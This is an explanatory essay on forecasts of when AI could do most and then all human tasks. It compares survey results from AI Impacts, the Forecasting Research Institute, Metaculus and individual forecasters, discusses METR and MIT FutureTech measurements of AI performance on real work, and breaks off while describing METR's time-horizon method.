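# When AI could do most human tasks and when all of them: forecasts to 2035 and the path in between

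## What a single date for full automation leaves open

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often give a single year by which AI systems could do all, or nearly all, of the tasks that people do, and 2035 is a common choice. AI will be able to do a tenth of these tasks, then half, then most, before it can do them all, and the end date doesn't show when it will reach each of those shares. Two forecasters who agree on 2035 could still disagree about whether AI will be able to do most office work by 2029 or hardly any of it.

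### The claim about 2035

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, first published *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. The article defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks better than humans". Its author thinks the chance of reaching AGI by 2035 is higher than 50%.

That claim is more careful than "AI will do everything by 2035". It covers almost all cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work such as laying bricks, and its probability of somewhat over a half leaves a substantial chance of a later date. The article also uses more than one target. The author extrapolates trends to a "digital worker" that could do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s, but when reasoning from AI companies' revenue, defines AGI as an AI that can do most remote-work tasks. AI may be able to do most cognitive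 tasks years before it can do almost all of them.

The author also splits the future into scenarios, and these differ in shape as well as in date. A fast scenario, with transformative effects within a few years, gets 40%. A medium scenario, before 2036, gets 30%: AI that can automate coding arrives in the early 2030s, and AI that outdoes experts follows either about a year later or after a slower stretch of three to ten years. The remaining 30% includes a world in which AI becomes very good at clearly defined tasks and never manages long, ill-defined ones, so that progress climbs and then stalls. (Adding 40 and 30 to get "70% for AGI before 2036" would over-read these numbers. The slower stretch could run past 2036, and the author warns that the figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.)

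### Tasks, occupations and the automation curve

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as an electrician's written quotation for rewiring a house. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. Researchers often take their lists of tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. An automation curve shows the share of human tasks that AI could do, at some stated standard, over time. The most-tasks date is when that share passes half, and the all-tasks date is when it reaches all tasks or nearly all.

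AI may be able to do all the tasks listed for an occupation and still not be able to do the whole job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer at Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, asked AI agents to do three pieces of real work. They had to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model, write an article from supplied data, and move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The agents fell short on all three. The writer then guessed that AI would have an even chance of rebuilding the web page by late 2027, moving the finished article by mid-2028, and writing the article by late 2028 or early 2029.

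The writer does not expect to be out of a job in 2029, though. The three tasks did not cover the whole job and were not chosen as its hardest parts. The work can also change. If AI comes to write better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the scarce skill becomes asking a good follow-up during the recording. The dates deserve little weight because they are one person's guesses after 30 to 60 minutes of trying each task, but it seems right that a job can continue after AI can do every task someone listed for it.

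The automation curve describes capability, meaning what AI could do if people used it. Adoption is what people in fact use it for. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, joins the two with a multiplication:

share of tasks automated = share that AI could do × fraction of those tasks that firms actually automate

If AI could do 60% of tasks and firms had automated a quarter of those, 15% of all tasks would be automated. In the model, the fraction of tasks AI could do that firms have automated starts low and follows an S-shaped curve, because a firm has to fit the AI into its systems, check its quality, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise the work around it.

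Confusing the two quantities creates apparent disagreements. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when the first capable system will exist and the economist is predicting when its use will show up in the labour market. Even explicit instructions may not prevent this confusion. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told the researchers they surveyed to "think feasibility, not adoption", but one possible explanation they give for a puzzling result is that some respondents thought about adoption anyway.

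### The settings behind a date

A date for when AI could do human tasks means little unless the forecaster specifies what share of tasks it must do, what level of human performance it must match, how reliably and at what cost, and whether physical work counts. An electrician's job is a useful test case because it mixes paperwork, judgement and manual work.

The share of a job that AI could do depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. If an electrician's job consisted of ten tasks, seven of them might be done on paper or by phone, such as quotations, parts orders, circuit plans and certificates, and take two hours of an eight-hour day. An AI that could do all seven would cover 70% of the tasks but only 25% of the hours. The date when AI could do most of the job would then have passed if measured in tasks, but would still be some way off if measured in hours. The date when AI could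 do all of it would not have changed on either measure.

Published percentages also depend on which tasks are in the denominator. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade AI output on more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the MIT FutureTech research group. The researchers first used GPT-4 to screen out tasks on which a language model would save less than 10% of the time. The study's success rates therefore apply to work that AI could plausibly help with, and would be lower as a share of all human work.

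A single date also leaves open which humans AI has to match. The Levels of AGI scale, proposed by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, places "Competent" AI at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" AI at the 90th, and the top level above all humans (*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses "a well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education, and treats an AI above the sample's median quite differently from one at its 99th percentile.

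For the electrician, these are very different standards. Few adults in a representative sample could trace a fault in a fuse box, so an AI that beat most of them at reasoning and memory might still be a poor electrician. Burnell and colleagues, who measure cognitive abilities, accept this and say that such tests do not replace trials on complete real-world tasks.

Mertens and colleagues' data give some idea of how many years a higher human standard adds to a forecast. Their graders judged how a manager would receive each AI output. Across all the models and tasks, 60% of outputs were at least minimally sufficient without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The share that was at least minimally sufficient rose by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If the shares meeting the higher standards rose at the same pace, requiring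 average quality would delay a given success rate by a little over a year, and requiring superior quality would delay it by three or four. This is a rough estimate, and the gap may well close faster.

Reliability matters most in work with many steps. 80,000 Hours uses the example of finding and booking a hotel. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the booking, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. With 90% reliability per step, it completes 20 steps about 12% of the time. With 99%, it does so about 82% of the time, so a small improvement per step can turn a useless tool into a useful one. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never notices and repairs one, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that checks its work.

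The date when AI can do a task depends on the success rate required. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a chosen success rate. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading models in September 2026 had time horizons of more than 16 hours at 50% success and about three hours at 80%, on tasks in coding, AI research and cybersecurity. The horizon has been doubling about every four months. Going from three hours to 16 takes 2.4 doublings, so if the trend holds, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date when AI can do 16-hour tasks by about ten months.

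Neither rate would be good enough for an electrician's safety certificate, where a single error can start a fire. The Epoch writer worried about a less serious error when an agent that had made up an article's footnotes hovered its cursor over the "publish" button, which would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

An average success rate also doesn't show how success is spread across tasks. An average of 60% could mean that AI succeeds six times in ten at every task, or that it always succeeds at 60% of tasks and never at the others. An employer who needs success nine times in ten could use AI for none of the tasks in the first case and 60% of them in the second. A curve of tasks done reliably can therefore have quite a different shape from a curve of average success.

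Forecasters leave cost unstated more often than any other condition. 80,000 Hours suggests that paying 100,000 times as much, to let a model think for far longer, could make some capabilities available two years early. So AI may be able to do a task in 2028 but be too expensive to use for it until 2030. In a single survey, Grace and colleagues use one definition that leaves out running costs and another that includes cost. They call an individual task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, but high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has to do every task better *and more cheaply* than human workers.

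*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds the cost of checking to the price of the AI's own work, because a person must also be able to verify the output affordably. An AI might plan the circuits for a house for a few pence, but if a qualified electrician needs an hour to check a plan that would have taken 70 minutes to draw up, the saving is ten minutes.

Physical work probably moves the electrician's date furthest. Mertens and colleagues' study left out purely physical tasks, so it tested only the desk side of the trades. Installation, maintenance and repair did best of the job families, at 69%, and legal work did worst, at 49.8%, but this doesn't show that AI is closer to replacing repairers than lawyers. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in late 2023 about installing the wiring in a new home, the combined forecast reached even odds only after 17 years, or around 2040. That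 date could easily be too late, since the same survey put a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics 27 years away and, according to 80,000 Hours, AI has already solved one. The Levels of AGI do not require physical ability, though having it makes a system more general, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains.

The definitions in use fill in these settings differently, and often leave them blank.

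| Definition | Share of tasks | Human standard | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, 80,000 Hours | almost all cognitive tasks | better than humans | not stated | left out |
| AGI, Sarma and colleagues | most economically valuable work | at or above human level | not stated | not stated |
| "Competent" AI, Levels of AGI | most tasks | median skilled adult | not stated | not required |
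| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | every task | better than human workers | cheaper than human workers | not stated |

The table has no column for reliability because none of the four definitions includes a success rate.

One person's forecast can vary widely depending on how many people AI must outperform and on how many tasks. *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, a personal blog post, gives a 75% chance that by the end of 2035 AI will be better than at least half of humans on more than a fifth of economically meaningful tasks. The chance falls to 40% for AI that is better than over 90% of humans on over 90% of tasks, and to 25% for AI that is better than everyone at everything, including physical work. Scott Alexander uses a different threshold in *My AI Opinions* (2026), where AGI means AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

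### Three paths to the same year

Even with every setting fixed, the path stays open. The example below is an illustration with invented numbers and not a forecast. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start of 2026 and 100% at the start of 2035, and it gets there in one of three ways:

- On the early rise, the curve passes 50% in 2028 and 90% in 2031, and AI then needs four more years for the last tenth.
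- On the straight line, AI gains ten percentage points every year.
- On the late jump, the curve creeps up to 20% by 2033 and covers the other 80 points in two years.

Between the points named here, each path runs straight.

The area under each path can be used to compare the paths over the whole period. A year in which AI could do every task counts as one year of full automation, and a year in which it could do half of them counts as half a year. The early rise averages 30% for two years, 70% for three and 95% for four, which makes 0.6 + 2.1 + 3.8 = 6.5 years. The straight line averages 55% for nine years, which makes about 5.0. The late jump averages 15% for seven years and 60% for two, which makes about 2.3.

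| Path | Share in 2028 | Share in 2030 | Share in 2033 | Passes 50% | Years of full automation, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rise | 50% | 77% | 95% | 2028 | 6.5 |
| Straight line | 30% | 50% | 80% | 2030 | 5.0 |
| Late jump | 13% | 16% | 20% | late 2033 | 2.3 |

A forecast that gave only the year 2035 would be equally right in all three worlds. But in 2030 AI can do about three quarters of tasks in one world and about a sixth in another, and the area under the curve is nearly three times as large for the early rise as for the late jump.

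If AI still reaches 90% of tasks in 2031 on the early-rise path but takes until 2045 to reach the last tenth, the area up to 2035 falls only from 6.5 years to 6.4. This ten-year delay changes the area far less than the choice between the early rise and the late jump, which changes it by more than four years even when the end date is the same.

The area is a crude measure because it counts every task equally and counts what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. If a few tasks that only people can do delay all the others, an early rise may be worth much less than we would expect from the 6.5 years, and the date when AI can do the last task regains some importance.

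The first question is which path the evidence favours, and the sources disagree. Mertens and colleagues find gradual gains across tasks of every length, while 80,000 Hours describes AI as typically bad at a kind of task until it suddenly improves. The second question is how the path affects output, wages and the time that people and governments have to prepare.

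## What surveys and individual forecasters say about each level

Few forecasters give dates for several levels of capability, which would let us plot the path they expect. The largest surveys ask when AI will be able to do everything, and they ask in two ways that produce dates more than half a century apart. For lower levels, we have to use answers about single tasks, a few forecasts that cover two or three levels, and a survey that asked people how much of their own work they expect AI to do.

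### The AI Impacts surveys

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the newest results from the longest-running survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the survey and held earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It invites people who have recently published at leading venues for AI research. It drew on two conferences in 2022, and has drawn on five conferences and a journal since 2023.

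In the 2023 round, 15% of those invited took part, which Grace and colleagues consider normal for a large expert survey. Most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. The respondents know a lot about AI research but, as far as Grace and colleagues know, have no unusual skill at forecasting.

Respondents answered one of two versions of every question about timing. Half got fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for there to be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that AI could do what the question described. The other half got fixed years and estimated how likely AI was to be able to do it within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues found that the two versions produced very different forecasts in 2023, although they should produce similar ones because both ask for three points on the same curve. The fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine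 intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave the same chance within 34 years. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

To combine the answers, they fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves that suits waiting times, to each respondent's three points. They then average all the curves, year by year:

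F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent *i*'s probability that AI will reach the milestone by year *t*, and *N* is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year F(t) reaches 50%.

The date when the average probability passes 50% can be very sensitive to a few answers when opinions are far apart. Suppose that 51 of 100 respondents are certain AI will reach a milestone by 2040, and 49 are certain it won't before 2100. The average passes 50% by 2040. If two of the 51 switch sides, it passes 50% only after 2100. Real answers are less extreme, but a small change in views can still move the date by decades.

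How the answers are combined also affects the forecast. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) gives the 2016 round's median answers for FAOL as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The median answer for a 50% chance corresponds to 2116, but the combined forecast from the same round reaches 50% only in 2136. Some of that 20-year difference may come from including the fixed-years answers, which tend to imply later dates.

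In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Portfolio.hu (2026), a Hungarian news site, reports on the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. They gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2098.

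| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 18 years in about two and a half years. Respondents gave even the newest answers before any of the 2025 and 2026 models came out. Since the date came forward in each of the last two rounds, the same people would probably give an earlier one now.

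The dates also depend on who answers. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, a gap nearly as large as the whole shift between 2022 and 2023. People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. If people at those companies expect faster progress than academics do, the published dates are later than the field as a whole expects.

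### Two milestones, 56 years apart

The gap in the last column of the table is hard to explain. HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation, but both require machines that are better and cheaper than people. For both questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL even looks slightly easier, because it only requires that someone *could* build the machines.

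In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi asks whether researchers really expect us to have AI that does everything better than we do and then leave it unused for several generations, even though AI would also be doing the AI research for much of that time. He suspects the respondents hadn't thought about it very hard.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,714 people the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and a separate group of 774 the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), so no respondent necessarily held both views. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same opinions on average, and the difference between their answers must come mostly from the questions.

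Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars, bans and economic collapse. In the 2023 forecast, the chance of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, which implies about 30% in 2037 if the rise is linear. The chance of FAOL in 2037 is 10%. To explain the whole gap, disruption would have to prevent two thirds of the cases in which AI would otherwise have reached that level by 2037. Very few respondents can have expected that much disruption, so the assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

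Another possibility, which Grace and colleagues raise from testing the questions, is that people picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". The FAOL group's other answers offer little support for this. Before the FAOL question, they had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). If they had seen physical work as the main obstacle, we'd expect more of them to have named jobs like building and plumbing.

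The FAOL group may instead have been thinking about adoption, despite the instruction. "Full automation of labour" sounds like something that happens to the labour market. Adoption could explain the gap between the two curves if respondents disagreed widely about how long it would take, with some expecting a few years and others a century. If everyone had added the same delay, the whole curve would have shifted later by the same number of years, but in 2023 the gap was ten years at the 10% level and 69 years at the 50% level. The FAOL curve looks more like the HLMI curve slowed down by a factor of almost four. Counting from 2023, a 10% chance takes 14 years instead of four, and a 50% chance takes 93 years instead of 24.

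The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then for their own example of an occupation that would be automated late, and only then for all occupations. They therefore had a difficult case in mind by the last question, while the HLMI group had to imagine "every task" without such examples. The order may also explain why computer and mathematical work topped the list of late occupations, since respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers.

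It isn't obvious that this makes the later date worse. Someone who has spent a few minutes on surgeons and scientists may have a better idea of what "everything" includes. But two other results from 2023 suggest that the researchers don't really believe in such a long gap:

- Grace and colleagues asked about AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answer was a 60% chance that it would exist within 30 years of HLMI. FAOL asks for less, at least on quality, so it too should more likely than not arrive within 30 years of HLMI.
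- Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and nowhere near the 93 for FAOL.

The HLMI date is therefore probably the better guide to when AI researchers expect AI to be able to do everything, although neither date deserves much confidence. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts instead treats the two questions as being about the same thing, and summarises the answers as a 20% chance by 2048 that AI could do all tasks or occupations and an 80% chance by 2103. In 2047 HLMI stands at 50% and FAOL at 10% or more, so a simple average of the two published curves would be at least 30%. The choices about how to fit and combine the answers must lower the figure by at least ten percentage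 points.

HLMI and FAOL are both forecast dates for when AI could do all tasks, so the 56 years between them don't measure how long AI will take to get from most tasks to all of them.

### What the answers about single tasks imply

The same surveys do contain something closer to a path. In 2023 each respondent gave dates for four of 39 tasks, which produced about 250 estimates for each task. The respondents gave at least even odds that AI could do 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years. Grace and colleagues also give the number of years until the other six reach even odds, so we can count how many tasks have reached that point by each date.

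| Year | Tasks with at least even odds | Share of the list | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 33 | 85% | folding laundry, building a payment site and 31 others |
| 2035 | 35 | 90% | replicating a machine-learning paper; working out the equations that govern a virtual world |
| 2040 | 36 | 92% | wiring a new home |
| 2042 | 37 | 95% | researching and writing a machine-learning paper |
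| 2045 | 38 | 97% | proving theorems that top journals would publish |
| 2050 | 39 | 100% | solving a famous open problem in mathematics |

This is an early rise with a long tail. The most-tasks date, at half of the list, falls before 2033, and the last six tasks take until 2050. For comparison, the same survey's HLMI date of 2047 comes just after the second-hardest task. (It comes before the hardest one, which needn't be a contradiction. An AI could be better than human workers at everything without solving a problem that no human worker has solved.)

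The list is a poor sample of human work. It includes playing Atari games, Go and poker, assembling LEGO and running a five-kilometre race as a two-legged robot, but leaves out nearly everything a nurse or an office manager does. Each task counts equally, regardless of its economic value. AI Impacts also kept all the tasks from 2016 on the list, even if AI could already do them, which raises the early part of the curve. AI might take much longer to be able to do half the tasks in a representative sample of paid work.

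If 80,000 Hours is right about the Millennium Prize problem, AI has already done the task that researchers placed last on the list, more than 20 years earlier than they predicted. That would mean they at least ranked the hard tasks in the wrong order.

Forecasts for single tasks have been much steadier than forecasts for all tasks together. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the even-odds date moved one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL 48 years earlier. Researchers moved 21 of the 32 tasks earlier and 11 later. Grace and colleagues report that, compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. So researchers brought the all-tasks date much closer while hardly changing their minds about what AI would be able to do in the next few years. The lower part of this curve therefore depends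 less on the survey year, though steady forecasts can still be wrong.

The forecasts for four occupations point to a similar pattern, but with a much longer wait for the last jobs. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to do the jobs of truck drivers and retail salespeople by about the mid-2030s, those of surgeons and AI researchers later, and all occupations by 2116. Four occupations are far too few to plot a curve, but they suggest that the FAOL group expected AI to be able to do some jobs before the next century.

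### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

AI Impacts surveys a new group of researchers each time, while the Forecasting Research Institute returns to the same panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. It also compares the panel's answers with the public's. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

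The institute's definition of AGI specifies most of the details that other forecasters leave out. AGI is a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

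This definition is close to an all-tasks milestone for desk work, despite the 90% figure, because it applies to every occupation. Suppose there were 100 desk occupations of equal size, and AI could do 95% of the tasks in 99 of them and 80% in the last. It could do almost 95% of all the tasks and still not count as AGI. The definition also sets a higher human standard than HLMI, which only has to beat human workers in general. It is more lenient on cost, since HLMI has to be cheaper than people.

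The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI by this definition will exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also say 80%, and their median year is 2047.

Quoting 2050 without the condition overstates the panel's confidence. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are rough, because the product of two medians may not match any panelist's view. The chance by 2035 must be below 20%, whereas 80,000 Hours puts it above 50% for AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The two definitions differ, but they are close enough that this looks like a real disagreement about the speed of progress.

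Part of the difference could arise because the institute asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. Agreement might come later than the system itself, because someone would have to compare AI with very good professionals in hundreds of occupations, and people could argue for years over a few doubtful cases. The standard is also somewhat unclear, because a footnote in the institute's post describes AGI as AI that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher bar for human performance than the full definition does, and it is vaguer about the tasks.

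The panel also forecast when AI will reach a much lower level. The median expert gives even odds that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. Superforecasters say 2028 and the public says 2037. The experts' date is 20 years earlier than their date for AI that can outdo strong professionals in every desk job.

The lower date, 2030, already looks too late. When the round opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than six months if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as 80,000 Hours says it has been. Even if the trend slows, 2030 could still be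 hard to defend. This is some reason to suspect that the panel's other dates are also too late, though it doesn't show that 2050 is wrong for AGI, which involves far more than software.

The wording of an earlier question to the same panel caused problems. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, collapses years of research into days and weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average expert gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI is useful but not transformative. A reader objected in the comments that this misreported the answers.

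The panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI in 2030, not how likely each scenario was to happen. A forecaster who is certain that AI in 2030 will be excellent at software but hopeless at curing cancer might expect 23% of her colleagues to pick "rapid" as the closest match, while giving the scenario as written no chance of happening. The AGI question is also about the panel's agreement, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so readers are less likely to misunderstand it.

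A less demanding definition produces very different answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66% within five years. Over half also thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of them must expect that breakthrough very soon. The poll is too small to give precise numbers, but the definition probably explains much of the large difference from the panel's 2050.

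### Forecasts for more than one level

When someone gives dates for two levels, it's tempting to subtract one from the other and call the result the time that AI will need to get from the lower level to the higher. With medians this can go badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks that three futures are equally likely:

| Future | Most tasks | All tasks | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, slow finish | 2028 | 2044 | 16 |
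| Middling start, quick finish | 2032 | 2034 | 2 |
| Late start, quick finish | 2040 | 2042 | 2 |
| **Median** | **2032** | **2042** | **2** |

The forecaster's median dates for the two levels are ten years apart, but her median for the gap between them is two years. She expects a quick finish in two futures out of three, though the median dates alone would suggest she expected a slow one. Averages don't have this problem, because the difference between the average dates equals the average gap, which here is 6.7 years. To learn how long a forecaster expects the gap to last, we have to ask directly, as AI Impacts did with its question about the 30 years after HLMI.

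In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of anyone who wants to take part, put "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker milestone is a single system that passes a set of written tests and learns a video game. The stronger one requires a system to pass a longer and harder conversation test and to have the physical skill to assemble a complicated model car. The two dates are a little over four years apart, but around 1,800 people answered one question and 1,900 the other, so the typical forecaster may expect a shorter or longer gap. Neither milestone measures the share of human work that AI can do, and an AI that can build a model car from instructions may still be unable to do most of a mechanic's job.

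Scott Alexander forecasts only one level, AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and expects a further delay before it does much of that work in practice. These percentages describe his uncertainty about when AI will reach that level, not the share of knowledge work it will be able to do in each year. They are consistent with AI reaching 90% gradually or all at once.

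The tiered forecast in *AI Capabilities Forecasts* tells us more about the path, because it fixes the year and changes the level. For the end of 2035, its author gives a 75% chance to the lowest of three tiers, 40% to the middle one and 25% to the top one, where AI beats everyone at everything. Any AI that meets a higher tier also meets the lower ones, so here we can subtract. At the end of 2035 the author sees:

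- a 25% chance that AI has not reached even the lowest tier
- a 35% chance that it has reached the lowest tier but not the middle one
- a 15% chance that it has reached the middle tier but not the top
- a 25% chance that it has reached the top.

If AI reaches the middle tier by then, the chance that it has also reached the top is 25 out of 40, or about 63%. So the author apparently expects that if AI gets that far, it will usually reach the top soon after. In the AI Impacts answers about single tasks, by contrast, AI gets through most of the list within ten years and then needs another 17 for the rest. The blog forecast is only one person's, so its format is more valuable than its numbers. If the large surveys asked for probabilities at several levels in the same year, we could read the expected path from them much more easily.

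In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the few results about AI doing most tasks. Over half of its staff expect AI to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic sells AI and benefits when people believe it will improve quickly. Its employees chose to work there, so they probably believed in fast progress before they joined. They also see new models before other people do, which could make them better informed.

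The two groups may disagree less than it appears, because they answered about different jobs. Much of the work at an AI company is programming and research, where AI has improved fastest, while US workers include nurses, cooks and roofers. Some respondents may also have considered whether their employer would use AI, not only what it could do. Still, the order of their answers fits a wider pattern. Portfolio.hu reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and that the median expert expects far less than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

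The table below lists each date with the level and standard it refers to. Only the rows for single tasks, the lowest tier and Anthropic's survey cover much less than nearly all work or nearly all desk work.

| Source | Level | Standard | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | every task (HLMI) | better and cheaper than human workers | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | every occupation (FAOL) | better and cheaper than human workers | 50% by 2098 |
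| Grace and colleagues, 2023 round | 33 of 39 listed tasks | set separately for each task; cost ignored | at least even odds by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional, at most five times the labour cost | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | software tasks of eight hours or more | 80% success | 50% by 2030 |
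| Playtech, on the Cybernews poll | a wide range of intellectual tasks | well-trained person | 66% of respondents say within five years or already |
| Metaculus, weaker question | a set of written tests and a video game | set separately for each test | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | harder tests and a physical assembly task | set separately for each test | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI could do the job | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
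| *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, lowest tier | more than a fifth of tasks | better than at least half of people | 75% by the end of 2035 |
| *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, middle tier | over 90% of tasks | better than over 90% of people | 40% by the end of 2035 |
| *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, top tier | everything, including physical work | better than everyone | 25% by the end of 2035 |
| Anthropic's survey | at least 80% of the respondent's current work | not stated | by 2030, according to over half of its staff and 5% of US workers |

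## Tests on real work: sudden or gradual gains

Tests on real tasks show what AI can already do and how fast it is improving, while surveys record what people expect of it. Two research groups have run enough tests to plot AI's success rate against both the length of the task and the release date of the model. METR tested software tasks, and MIT FutureTech tested written work from nearly every kind of occupation. Both found fast progress, but they disagree about whether the gains are sudden or gradual.

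Mertens and colleagues at MIT call the two possible patterns of improvement crashing waves and rising tides. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, while its success rate on much shorter and much longer tasks barely changes. In a rising tide, its success rate improves on tasks of every length at once, but more gradually. AI could then reach a middling success rate on most tasks years before it could do any of them reliably. With crashing waves, it would become reliable at one group of tasks while still failing at the next.

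### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates from time to time, explains the method. The tasks, more than a hundred of them, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

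log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

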